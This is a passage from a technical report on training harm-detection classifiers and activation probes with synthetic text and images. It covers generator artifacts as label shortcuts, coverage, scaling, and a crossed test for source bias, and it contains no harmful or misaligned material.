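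Lakara and colleagues got these results with a method designed to remove traces of the generator. One language model writes harmful queries, and a second compares each with a real query and explains which looks synthetic. A third model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeats. Without this process, the off-topic guard's macro F1 was 0.45, which implies it caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries.

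That is close to how a guard would behave if it judged queries by their source. But GPT-5.2 did about as badly without training on the synthetic queries, so the definition of "off-topic" may have been hard to apply. The repeated rewriting could have made the queries' content more realistic as well as removing artifacts.

The correlation between source and label also affected the method itself. When the researchers let the process rewrite the second model's instructions too, that model's task drifted from judging whether a query looked synthetic to judging whether it looked harmful. Every synthetic query was harmful, so either judgment gave the right answer. The researchers then kept the second model's instructions fixed.

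The test sets contain no synthetic queries, so they can't reveal false alarms on harmless generated text, such as a question a chatbot drafted for a user.

A milder version of the design adds synthetic examples to a few real harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using 1,750 legitimate emails and between 1 and 10 real spam emails. GPT-4o-mini then wrote more spam based on the real ones. When the generated emails doubled the number of spam examples, the five best probes caught 10 percentage points more spam at a false alarm rate of 1%. This was about as useful as doubling the number of real spam emails. But using generated emails to increase the number of spam examples 10 or 20 times made performance worse, especially when there were very few real ones.

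Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to overfit to the style of the generated emails. This report's earlier log-odds calculation fits that explanation. All the legitimate emails were real, so if half the spam is real too, being real lowers an email's log-odds of being spam by ln(2), or 0.7. If only one spam email in 20 is real, it lowers them by ln(20), or 3.0. But some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other, which could have hurt the probes regardless of style. One type of probe kept improving even at a factor of 20.

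### When one generator writes both classes

Even when one model writes both classes, the classifier may learn a boundary that works only on generated text. The best evidence on this comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, in which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where an AI system's reply could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. This category is broader than harm, but it raises the same problem.

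GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. At first it relied too heavily on certain words, so the researchers had it invent a range of situations and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They discarded ambiguous examples and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples whose labels could be predicted from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

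The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, five of them natural, including doctors' notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

The probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues did far worse. They were trained on malicious prompts from some sources and harmless prompts from others, and they missed most malicious prompts in unfamiliar datasets. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that how a developer assembles the two classes matters more than whether the text is synthetic.

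A probe can have a high AUROC and still be too inaccurate to use alone. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model.

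GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned its criteria for what counts as high-stakes. The researchers checked samples by hand and found substantial agreement with its labels. The best language model, which wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels, matched them more often than the probes did, so the labels can't be purely a quirk of GPT-4o. But the researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, which makes the test easier than real use.

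The probe still relied somewhat on particular words despite the filter. It classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of serious cases.

A small amount of data from the intended setting helped a great deal. Further training on just 32 labelled conversations from the outside datasets improved the probes, and with more such conversations they outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 of these conversations, probes first trained on synthetic data did better than probes trained on the conversations alone.

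The guard model *HaloGuard 1.0* is another success of this kind. Its smaller version had an average F1 of 0.909 on seven public benchmarks, the highest of the open guard models in the comparison, some of which were over 30 times larger. But the developers imitated the style of existing prompts, some of which came from benchmarks, so the test prompts may resemble the training data more than they seem to.

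### Why coverage matters

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, work out when good performance on synthetic data guarantees good performance on real data. They assume that the right label for a given example doesn't depend on whether it is real or synthetic. A simple form of the guarantee is

excess error on real data ≤ M × excess error on synthetic data.

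Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. M is the largest factor by which any kind of example is more common in real data than in synthetic data. If veiled threats make up 2% of the synthetic texts and 10% of the real ones, and no other kind of text is more common in the real data, then M is 5. A classifier that misclassifies half of the veiled threats and nothing else has an error of 1% on synthetic text and 5% on real text.

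If a kind of real text never appears in the synthetic data, M has no limit and the guarantee disappears. This could happen for all human text at once if every generated text carries an artifact that human text lacks, because then, strictly speaking, no text in the synthetic data would fully match human text.

Odunlami and colleagues prove that a flexible enough classifier can then be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on real data. They deliberately built an image classifier that fails this way, with error rates of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs. But among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on photographs.

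Good performance on real data can be proved if neither the classifier's score nor the probability of the correct label changes abruptly between similar examples. What the classifier learns from each synthetic example then also applies to the real examples close to it. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how much of the real data is close enough to the synthetic examples.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured something similar for probes that detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models generated between 10 and 590 training conversations for each probe, with equal numbers in each class. The 14 test sets contained 6,462 conversations in total.

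Each generator received two kinds of prompt. The general prompt defined the task and gave an example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table compares the AUROC of probes trained on generated conversations with that of probes trained on the same number of conversations from the test sets' source collections. The AUROC for generated conversations is averaged over the four generators.

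| Task | General prompt, 170 examples | Detailed prompt, 170 examples | Collected conversations, 170 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Following instructions | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

A good description of the expected conversations nearly closed the gap for high-stakes situations, but not for following instructions. The last column doesn't isolate the advantage of human text, because its conversations came from the same collections as the test sets, and some of them contain generated text.

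The result for harmful replies is evidence that the probes weren't just detecting topics. In three of the four test sets, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that detected only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.5 on those sets.

### Data need and final accuracy

Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

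where A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches, and k sets its steepness. The remaining number, m, is the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half of the total improvement. With L = 0.5, U = 0.9 and m = 20, for example, a probe reaches 0.7 after 20 examples.

To measure coverage, Checkervarty sorted the generated conversations into one kind per test set and trained probes on different selections. The table gives medians over test sets and generators.

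| Task | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Half-gain size, only the kind tested | Share of the gain without the kind tested | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 8 | 7 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 18 | 7 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 117 | 11 | 67% | 0.80 |

Probes learned each kind of conversation about equally quickly, but the tasks differed in how well training on one kind carried over to others. A probe trained to spot high-stakes medical notes could also spot high-stakes chatbot conversations. Training a probe to spot unjustified refusals helped it much less in spotting replies that contradict a supplied document.

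A developer can use this to estimate how much data a new task needs, without any text from real users. If there are K kinds of conversation, and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of T on the others, the estimate is

mixed half-gain size ≈ (half-gain size for one kind) × (1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)).

For following instructions, with K = 6 kinds and T = 0.80, the estimated multiplier is 3. The measured multiplier was about 6, so the estimate is rough. For high-stakes situations, with K = 4 and T = 0.98, the estimate is 1.1, close to the measured 1.3.

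Together, the generator, the probed model and the prompt explained less than 10% of the variation in the half-gain size, while the task and test set explained 42% to 45%. Within instruction following, however, the generator alone explained 22% to 25%. The small overall share does not rule out an effect of generator artifacts. Each generator wrote both classes, so the mere presence of its artifacts could not reveal the label, and artifacts common to all four generators would not produce differences between them.

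The half-gain size also measures only how fast a probe approaches its best performance, not how good that performance is. Probes trained on collected conversations of the right kind approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated conversations levelled off at typical values between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the task, and adding more generated examples of the same kind didn't help. For one test set, changing the generator's prompt moved the final AUROC by 0.23. The half-gain size barely changed between prompts that stayed close to the test set.

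The choice of generator can greatly affect accuracy on a particular task, though no generator was best overall. With 590 examples and the detailed prompt, probes trained on Llama's conversations were the best of the four at detecting high-stakes situations (0.95) and the worst at detecting harmful replies (0.86). On the instruction-following task, scores ranged from 0.71 with Nemotron to 0.93 with DeepSeek.

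McKenzie and colleagues filtered out examples with giveaway words. Doing the same made no measurable difference in Checkervarty's experiments, but those used different data, much of it written to fool a probe, so the filtering may still have helped in the earlier study.

The weak results on instructions resemble those of Kirch and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on responses that the monitored model did not produce. As Checkervarty summarises it, they found that how a developer generates responses matters most for behaviours defined by intent rather than by the surface of the text. For example, a lie and an honest mistake may use exactly the same words. A generator can easily write a false statement on request, but the result may lack whatever distinguishes a model that is really trying to deceive. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap between domains may require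 much more varied training data.

### Hate speech from one generator to eight

Researchers were adding generated text to hate speech datasets before current chatbots existed. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the hateful and harmless text in each of five human-labelled datasets. They added 240,000 generated examples, half of them hateful, to the human ones, then trained three classifiers on four datasets at a time and tested them on the fifth.

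Training with generated text raised F1 on the human-written test data by an average of between 6.7% and 31.7%, depending on the classifier, compared with training without it. For two of the classifiers, most of the improvement came from higher recall. The baseline scores for one test dataset are identical to those from a different experiment in the paper, which may be a mistake. On each of the other four datasets, F1 rose for all three classifiers.

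A separate copy of GPT-2 wrote the generated examples for each class, so a classifier could have learned to predict the labels from traces of the two copies. The classifiers still improved, perhaps because the training data also included human examples of both classes. When the researchers tested on the same dataset they had trained on, 10,000 generated examples modelled on that dataset helped more than tens of thousands of human-labelled examples from the other datasets. Resemblance to the target data apparently mattered more than human authorship. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports a similar result for toxic text, where generated additions to small datasets often worked as well as real labelled examples.

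In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hate speech classifiers on generated text without adding human-written examples. They used GPT-4o to describe the people likely to have written hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and added descriptions of ordinary people. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which these characters expressed positive or negative views about 34 identity groups. Six language models and moderation tools voted on whether each text was hateful. The final training set had 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

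DeBERTa-v3, a small language model trained only on this data, had an average F1 of 0.737 on three human-written benchmarks and 0.889 on a generated one. This gap is weak evidence that DeBERTa-v3 relied on artifacts, because GPT-4o-mini had a similar gap (0.766 and 0.892) without this training. The generated benchmark is probably easier.

Comparing the same model before and after training on PersonaHate is more informative. Four of the models in the table had already been trained on earlier hate speech or toxicity datasets, while Llama-3.1-8B is a general-purpose model.

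| Model | Human-written benchmarks: F1 before → after | Generated benchmark: F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 0.696 → 0.716 | 0.754 → 0.868 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 0.691 → 0.698 | 0.781 → 0.871 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.738 → 0.738 | 0.794 → 0.878 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.771 → 0.763 | 0.827 → 0.871 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.682 → 0.759 | 0.783 → 0.858 |

Llama improved equally on human and generated text, which is good evidence that it learned something about hate speech in general from the synthetic data. But the four specialised classifiers improved almost only on the generated benchmark. They may have had little left to learn about human hate speech, or have learned features specific to generated text. The overall averages don't show this difference because they combine all four benchmarks.

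With 10,000 examples about five identity groups, replacing one generator with eight raised DeBERTa's average F1 on the human-written benchmarks from 0.673 to 0.723. Keeping one generator but covering all 34 groups raised it to 0.701. Both changes may have widened the range of content, so the gain from using eight generators doesn't prove that a single generator's artifacts were the problem.

PersonaHate also shows how mixing generators can create a new correlation between source and label. The judges rated 18.7% of Llama's texts as hateful but 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. In the full collection, the three commercial models wrote about 5% of the hateful texts and 23% of the rest. If the final training set kept these proportions, a classifier could have learned to treat the style of commercial models as a sign that a text is harmless. Balancing the classes for each generator as well as for each identity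 group would have prevented this.

Generated insults can also be too repetitive. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. Models trained on generated toxic text did up to 30% worse than those trained on human text. The researchers attribute this to the small vocabulary of insults in the generated text. Rewriting is a different task from classification, but a classifier trained on the same few insults could miss others.

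### What the successful cases have in common

In most of the successful cases, the classifier could not do well in training just by distinguishing generated text from human text. McKenzie and colleagues, Checkervarty and the HaloGuard developers used synthetic examples for both classes, and Wullach and colleagues added equal numbers to each. The main exception is the Fence injection guard, whose developers tried to remove the differences between real and generated queries. Even the version without this step did well, so the task itself probably suited training on generated text.

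The successful studies also deliberately varied the content by specifying situations, speakers, identity groups or narrow types of harm instead of repeatedly asking for "a harmful example". Checkervarty's results suggest that this variety matters most when a classifier learns little from examples of one kind about the others.

Synthetic data also works better when people agree on the labels. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a systematic review, describes a study of ten classification tasks in which real training data always gave better results than synthetic data alone. The gap was small for tasks with little subjectivity and much larger for subjective ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did worse on datasets where human annotators agreed less. Subjectivity is a disadvantage for harm classification, where borderline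 cases often depend on judgment.

Human examples become more useful than synthetic ones as a dataset grows. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of classification in several languages, the two were about equally useful up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, performance kept rising with human data but began to level off with synthetic data.

Generated text can still reduce the number of human examples a developer needs. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that, for classifying emotions in human-written text, training on a small set of human comments plus generated ones worked almost as well as training on a full human dataset. As with two-stage training on images, a harm classifier would need human examples of both harmful and harmless text.

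## How much of the loss comes from artifacts and how much from content?

In ordinary image recognition, wrong or missing content usually reduces accuracy more than generator artifacts do. Artifacts matter more when classes differ only in small details, such as the wing tips of two versions of the same aircraft. Researchers can separate the two causes for ordinary images because they have plenty of real photographs of every class, but they rarely have enough real harmful images to do the same.

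Most of these studies use the same generator for every class, so its artifacts reveal little about the label and can't serve as a shortcut. They instead lower accuracy by hiding or distorting the details that separate the classes. A harm classifier trained on synthetic harmful images and natural harmless ones could lose those details and also learn the artifacts as a shortcut.

### Generated images or the photographs behind them

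Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier learns anything from Stable Diffusion's images that it would not learn from the relevant images in that collection. They built a synthetic and a real training set for each of five recognition tasks. For the synthetic set, a language model wrote captions that mentioned each class, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them. For the real set, they searched LAION-2B for images whose captions named the class or whose CLIP features were close to it. They kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the label, then fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one set or the other.

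Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised the encoder's accuracy on a test of 100 aircraft types from 64.9% to 68.7%. Fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%, and 15,000 retrieved images worked as well as 500,000 generated ones. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks, and on some tasks the generated images made the encoder worse.

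These accuracies come from linear probing, in which the researchers train a new final layer on the benchmark's own photographs. With that layer, 500,000 generated images and 15,000 retrieved ones both gave about 72% accuracy. Without it, accuracy was 28.9% for the generated images and 39.5% for the retrieved ones. The encoder apparently learned what aircraft look like from the generated images, but learned less about how to tell types of aircraft apart. A developer with no real harmful images can't train a final layer on them, so the scores without that layer are the better guide for harm classification.

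Generated images didn't complement the retrieved ones either. When Geng and colleagues added them to the full set of retrieved aircraft, accuracy fell.

### Adding artifacts to real photographs

The generated aircraft had some blurred edges, which are artifacts, and many had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, which is a content error. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, so a picture of one with two on each wing trains the classifier on a false feature.

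To separate these faults, the researchers put artifacts into the retrieved photographs. They added random noise to a photograph x, with a strength γ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). Stable Diffusion then removed the noise, as it does when it draws a new picture:

x(γ) = denoise(add noise(x, γ), γ).

At low strengths, the generated image shows the same plane from the same angle but has the generator's artifacts. At higher strengths, the generator invents more of the picture. The researchers made versions of the dataset at a range of strengths and fine-tuned CLIP on each one.

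Artifacts and content both seem to have contributed to the loss in the aircraft results. Even the weakest regeneration of the photographs lowered accuracy, which a change in content alone would not explain. Artifacts can't account for the whole loss either, because photographs regenerated at a strength of 0.5 were still much better for training than fully generated images. On ImageNet, which has broad classes such as "tabby cat", accuracy hardly changed until the strength reached about 0.5.

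At strengths of 0.6 and above, regeneration damaged the engines and wheels too, yet these pictures still outperformed the fully generated ones. Geng and colleagues suspect they did so because they kept the composition of the originals. If so, the fully generated images lacked the range of angles, distances and backgrounds found in real photographs, as well as correct engines.

The experiment doesn't divide the loss exactly between artifacts and content. Regenerating an image can erase small real details as well as add artifacts, which would exaggerate the effect of artifacts. But the effect could also be understated, because regenerating an image at half strength may add fewer artifacts than generating one from scratch.

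### The decoder's share

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) measure one part of the loss exactly in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They passed 100,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes through a generator's encoder and decoder without adding noise, the same step that produces aligned pairs for detectors. They trained a 50-layer network from scratch on the copies and tested it on unaltered photographs. They also trained it on images that the generators made from the class names alone.

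| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% |
| Photographs copied by Stable Diffusion 1.5's decoder | 70.5% |
| Photographs copied by FLUX's decoder | 70.6% |
| Images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% |
| Images generated by FLUX | 19.3% |

The decoder accounts for 2.5 of the 27.5 points lost with Stable Diffusion and 2.4 of the 53.7 points lost with FLUX. The loss from the decoder was much larger for networks given only the finest detail in each picture, whose accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37%. Networks given only the coarse structure lost less than two points. So decoders damage fine detail, but recognising a broad class rarely requires it. This fits the difference between aircraft and ImageNet in the regeneration experiment.

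The decoder's small share of the loss is a minimum for artifacts as a whole, because they also have other sources. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained networks on depth maps, which record the estimated distance to each point and remove colour and texture. The gap between real and generated training data was smaller with depth maps, and larger for a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Unrealistic texture therefore adds to the loss. More detailed prompts improved the structure of the generated images but had little effect on their texture.

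### Newer generators can be worse teachers

The same study compared 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Newer ones follow prompts better and make more attractive pictures, but networks trained on their images generally did worse on photographs. The table shows results for five of the generators, using class names as prompts.

| Generator | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
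|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier scored 97.9% on generated images and 9.9% on photographs, but artifacts from the decoder account for only a few points of that gap. Networks trained on photographs could classify the generated images fairly easily, so most of those images showed the right object. The researchers conclude that newer models draw each class in a narrow, attractive style, with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. A network can learn to separate such pictures without learning how varied the real objects look.

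Part of the decline may come from the test itself, which used the same low guidance setting for all the generators. Guidance controls how strictly a picture follows its prompt, and the best value differs between models. The decline also isn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than version 2.1 from the year before (30.5%).

Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to new generators. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, trained classifiers on medical images from Google's Nano Banana and tested them on real ones. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.792 on one dataset and 0.877 on another. Classifiers trained on the same number of real images reached 0.845 and 0.908, and neither difference was statistically significant. These tasks have only two classes, and X-rays follow a standard layout,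 so a lack of variety probably matters less than it does for ImageNet.

Artifacts and framing caused much of the loss in the X-ray study. The raw images had watermarks and showed more of the body than a normal X-ray does. Before the researchers cropped them, the AUROC was 0.643 on the first dataset and 0.865 on the second. Cropping closed about three quarters of the gap to real training data on the first dataset and a little over a quarter on the second. It removed the watermarks and corrected the framing at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more.

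Synthetic training is not necessarily the cause of such gaps. The AUROC of the synthetically trained classifier for retinal detachment fell from 0.963 on a public dataset to 0.663 on a private one, but that of a model fine-tuned on real images fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628.

In a smaller comparison in *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), models trained on scientific images from Nano Banana Pro, a newer commercial generator, also scored higher than those trained on images from Qwen-Image, an open one (58.1 against 57.1). Whether newer generators help a classifier seems to depend on the subject and the prompts. More realistic images don't guarantee that a classifier will work on real data, since Odunlami and colleagues prove that it can fail even when the real and synthetic distributions are arbitrarily close by a standard measure of distance.

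### Missing variety and missing detail

A generator's content can fall short because its images are too alike or because it can't depict the object accurately. These problems need different remedies, as Kim, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *LoFT*. They fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images per class from Stable Diffusion 2.1, made in several ways. One method used only class names as prompts, and another added captions of 16 real photographs per class. In LoFT, they adapted copies of the generator to individual photographs and blended pairs of these copies to generate new images.

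| Training images | Aircraft | Textures | Scenes | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP as released) | 24.7% | 44.4% | 62.6% | 89.2% |
| Generated from class names | 26.5% | 53.7% | 67.0% | 92.5% |
| Generated from captions | 26.6% | 63.9% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Generated with LoFT | 66.1% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 93.2% |

Captions helped with textures and scenes, where the problem was a lack of variety. They didn't help with aircraft, because a caption can't make the generator draw an engine shape it never learned. Adapting the generator to photographs raised aircraft accuracy by almost 40 points. Every version used the same decoder, so the traces it leaves in images can't have been the main obstacle. But the adaptation may also have made the textures more realistic, so the gain can't all be attributed to content.

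Adapting a generator separately for each class can also leave traces that reveal the label. *Generative Quantum Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Detection using Augmented Datasets* (2026) used one small generator for malignant images, one for benign and one for normal. When all three rebuilt the same 283 real images, a classifier could tell above chance which generator had made each copy. Since the content was the same, the generators must have left different traces, which would have revealed the label in training. LoFT's adapted generators could also leave such traces, but its gains can't come from them because the test photographs have none.

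*Beyond Objects* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a missing detail the wing of the Boeing 747-400, which is slightly longer than the 747-300's and has a small upright tip. With five photographs per class, CLIP identified 44.4% of aircraft correctly. Adding 100 images per class from an adapted generator raised this to 57.4%, slightly above the 55.7% achieved with ten photographs per class and no synthetic images. But two methods that relied on an unadapted generator lowered accuracy to about 43%.

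Yang and colleagues also shuffled backgrounds and poses between classes when they generated images. If all five photographs of one aircraft show it on a runway, a generator adapted to them may put every copy on a runway, and the classifier could learn to recognize the runway instead of the plane. The gain from synthetic images here is consistent with the loss Geng and colleagues saw when they added synthetic images to 139,000 retrieved ones, because five photographs leave a classifier with much more to learn.

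### More images don't replace missing content

Generating more pictures is cheap, so it matters whether quantity can make up for poor content. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained ImageNet classifiers on up to 64 million generated images. Up to about 4 million, the test loss L fell with the number of images D according to a power law:

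L ∝ (1/D)^k.

A larger k means extra data helps more. For example, ten times as many images would reduce the loss by 37% if k were 0.2, but by only 21% if k were 0.1. Even with the best prompts and settings, k was lower for generated images than for photographs.

A network trained on 4 million images from Stable Diffusion reached 52.7% accuracy on a second set of test photographs, and training on 64 million raised this only to 55.0%. Training on half a million photographs gave 55.7%. The network's size was probably part of the limit, since a larger network kept improving for longer.

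Better prompts raised accuracy more than additional images did. With 1.3 million images from the same generator at the same guidance, accuracy ranged from 38.4% to 55.0% depending on the prompts, and was highest with captions of real photographs. With those captions, raising the guidance from 2 to 10 lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 33.6%, because the images became more alike.

Fan and colleagues found that accuracy on some classes stayed poor however many generated images they added. Stable Diffusion couldn't draw most of these classes correctly, and the researchers consider this the main reason generated images scale badly.

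Generated images had one clear advantage on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where training on a million of them led to 52.9% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for a million photographs. On ordinary photographs, training on generated images led to 40.4% accuracy and training on photographs to 66.7%. A platform that has to recognise harm in both drawings and photographs may therefore benefit from training on both generated images and photographs, especially since classifiers trained on photographs made more mistakes on violent and sexual images in the style of oil paintings.

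### Which harms resemble aircraft?

None of these studies tested harm categories, so applying their results to harm is an inference. Geng and colleagues even filtered explicit images out of the photographs they retrieved.

Among harm categories, extremist symbols are probably the most like aircraft. Two emblems may differ by one stroke or the direction of a hook, and a generator can easily draw either one wrongly. A classifier trained on the result could miss the real emblem and flag harmless designs that look like the generator's mistake. Weapons are similar when the policy treats real guns differently from replicas, as are injuries when the classifier has to distinguish bruises from birthmarks or self-harm scars from surgical scars. In these categories, both wrong details and faint artifacts are likely to reduce accuracy.

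Open nudity, large fires and people pointing guns at each other are more like the broad ImageNet classes. A classifier can recognise them from shapes and arrangements that a decoder preserves, so artifacts that don't predict the label should reduce its performance only slightly. The greater risk is that the generator shows every fight in the same street and from the same distance.

The label "violence" can cover both kinds, so a developer can't judge the risk from the category name alone. The risk depends on how small the deciding detail is and whether the generator can draw it. Cat and dog breeds also differ in small ways, but training on images generated from breed names alone gave 92.5% accuracy in the *LoFT* experiment. CLIP could recognize most of the breeds beforehand, and Stable Diffusion's training data probably included many labelled photographs of them. That data is unlikely to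 include as many photographs of a banned group's emblem.

### What a safety filter leaves out

Some gaps in content may be deliberate. The company behind a generator can remove harmful images from its training data, refuse certain prompts or block certain outputs. These measures would affect extreme examples more than mild ones, and the extreme ones are often what a harm classifier most needs to catch. Evidence on how much this weakens image classifiers seems to be lacking. Deshpande and colleagues describe a similar problem for text, where safer language models write fewer of the bad replies that a detector needs.

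Suppose a developer requests 1,000 images each of mild, graphic and extreme violence, and receives 950, 600 and 50. Extreme violence then makes up 3% of the dataset, compared with a third of the request. Requesting more images of every kind would not change this share.

The classifier might still recognise extreme violence if it looks like a stronger form of what the training images show, for example with more blood. It would be more likely to fail when extreme cases look different from the training images, as burns do from cuts. It would then miss photographs of burns even if the dataset contained no artifacts.

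A generator that softens a request instead of refusing it causes a different problem. If the prompt is for a stabbing but the output shows two people arguing, and the developer copies the label from the prompt, the classifier learns to label arguments as violent. Human ratings collected by Giakoumoglou and colleagues showed that such mismatches can be common for sexual prompts, even without a known filter.

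Retrieving real images, which was the better option for aircraft, is possible for some harms. Qu and colleagues did this for UnsafeBench, but most of the real images they found for violence were safe, so people would still have to view and label the images. In most cases, the law prohibits collecting child sexual abuse imagery this way for training data.

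## How can a developer test for the shortcut and prevent it?

A developer can test for the shortcut by running the classifier on harmful and harmless examples, both natural and generated. A classifier that has learned to associate a generator's artifacts with harm will flag generated examples more often than natural ones, whether or not they are harmful. To prevent the shortcut, the developer has to make an example's source useless for predicting its label. That is hard to do fully without some natural harmful examples, and where the law forbids holding them, only an authorised body can complete the test.

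### The crossed test

The table gives invented results for two image classifiers.

| Share of images flagged | Relies on artifacts | Finds photographs harder |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful generated images | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful photographs | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless generated images | 12% | 1% |
| Harmless photographs | 1% | 5% |

A classifier that has learned generator artifacts flags generated images more often than photographs, whether or not they are harmful. One that is simply less accurate on photographs misses more of the harmful ones and wrongly flags more of the harmless ones. Both miss more harmful photographs, so a test on harmful images alone can't tell them apart. Ricker and colleagues used similar reasoning to separate biased detectors from detectors that had only lost evidence.

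To put numbers on this, convert each share to log-odds and subtract the figure for photographs from the figure for generated images. Call the result d. For the first classifier, d is 2.5 for harmful images and 2.6 for harmless ones. For the second, it is 2.5 and −1.7. Then

source shift = (d for harmful + d for harmless) / 2,

difficulty gap = (d for harmful − d for harmless) / 2.

The first classifier has a source shift of 2.6 and a difficulty gap of about 0. The second has a source shift of 0.4 and a difficulty gap of 2.1.

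Real results will often fall in between. A classifier trained only on generated street fights might miss many harmful photographs but flag harmless photographs and harmless generated images at about the same rate. Its d would be high for harmful images and near 0 for harmless ones, so the source shift and the difficulty gap would be about equal. To resolve this, the developer can match the content by describing each photograph, generating a new image from the description, and having people confirm that the new image deserves the same label.

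File handling needs the same care. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in Chameleon, a benchmark of images collected from the web, every real image is 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of the 11,170 generated images is. A crossed test that used such a collection would measure the effect of width along with the effect of the generator.

Even a sensible correction can change the result. In another benchmark, Synthbuster, the photographs were much larger than the generated images, so Pandey matched their sizes in two ways. Pandey's detector caught 4.4 percentage points more generated images than a rival detector when the photographs were shrunk, but 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped. A developer should run the crossed test with both kinds of matching and be wary of a source shift that appears with only one.

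### How many items the test needs

To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed from each source is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80% takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 harmful items per source. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 1% to 3% takes about 765 harmless items per source. The whole test needs about 1,930 items across the two sources.

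These figures apply to each kind of harm separately, because a classifier can do better on generated images for one kind and worse for another, as several did on UnsafeBench. The 603 UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled for ShieldGemma 2 would have been too few to detect this change in false alarms even if all had been harmless.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more items. Distinguishing 90% recall from 85% takes about 680 harmful items per source. A developer with only 50 harmful photographs could still detect a large drop in recall, such as from 90% to 68%. The formula assumes independent items, so ten images from one prompt count for less than ten images from different prompts.

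Pairing each photograph with a generated version of the same scene makes the test more efficient. Only the scenes where the classifier's two verdicts differ then matter to the comparison. If the classifier catches only the generated version in 12% of harmful scenes and only the photograph in 2%, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect the difference.

### Testing on a held-out generator

The developer can add a held-out generator to the crossed test as a third source, giving it the same harmful and harmless prompts as the training generator and saving its images in the same way. People should label these images, since the new generator may depict some harms less clearly.

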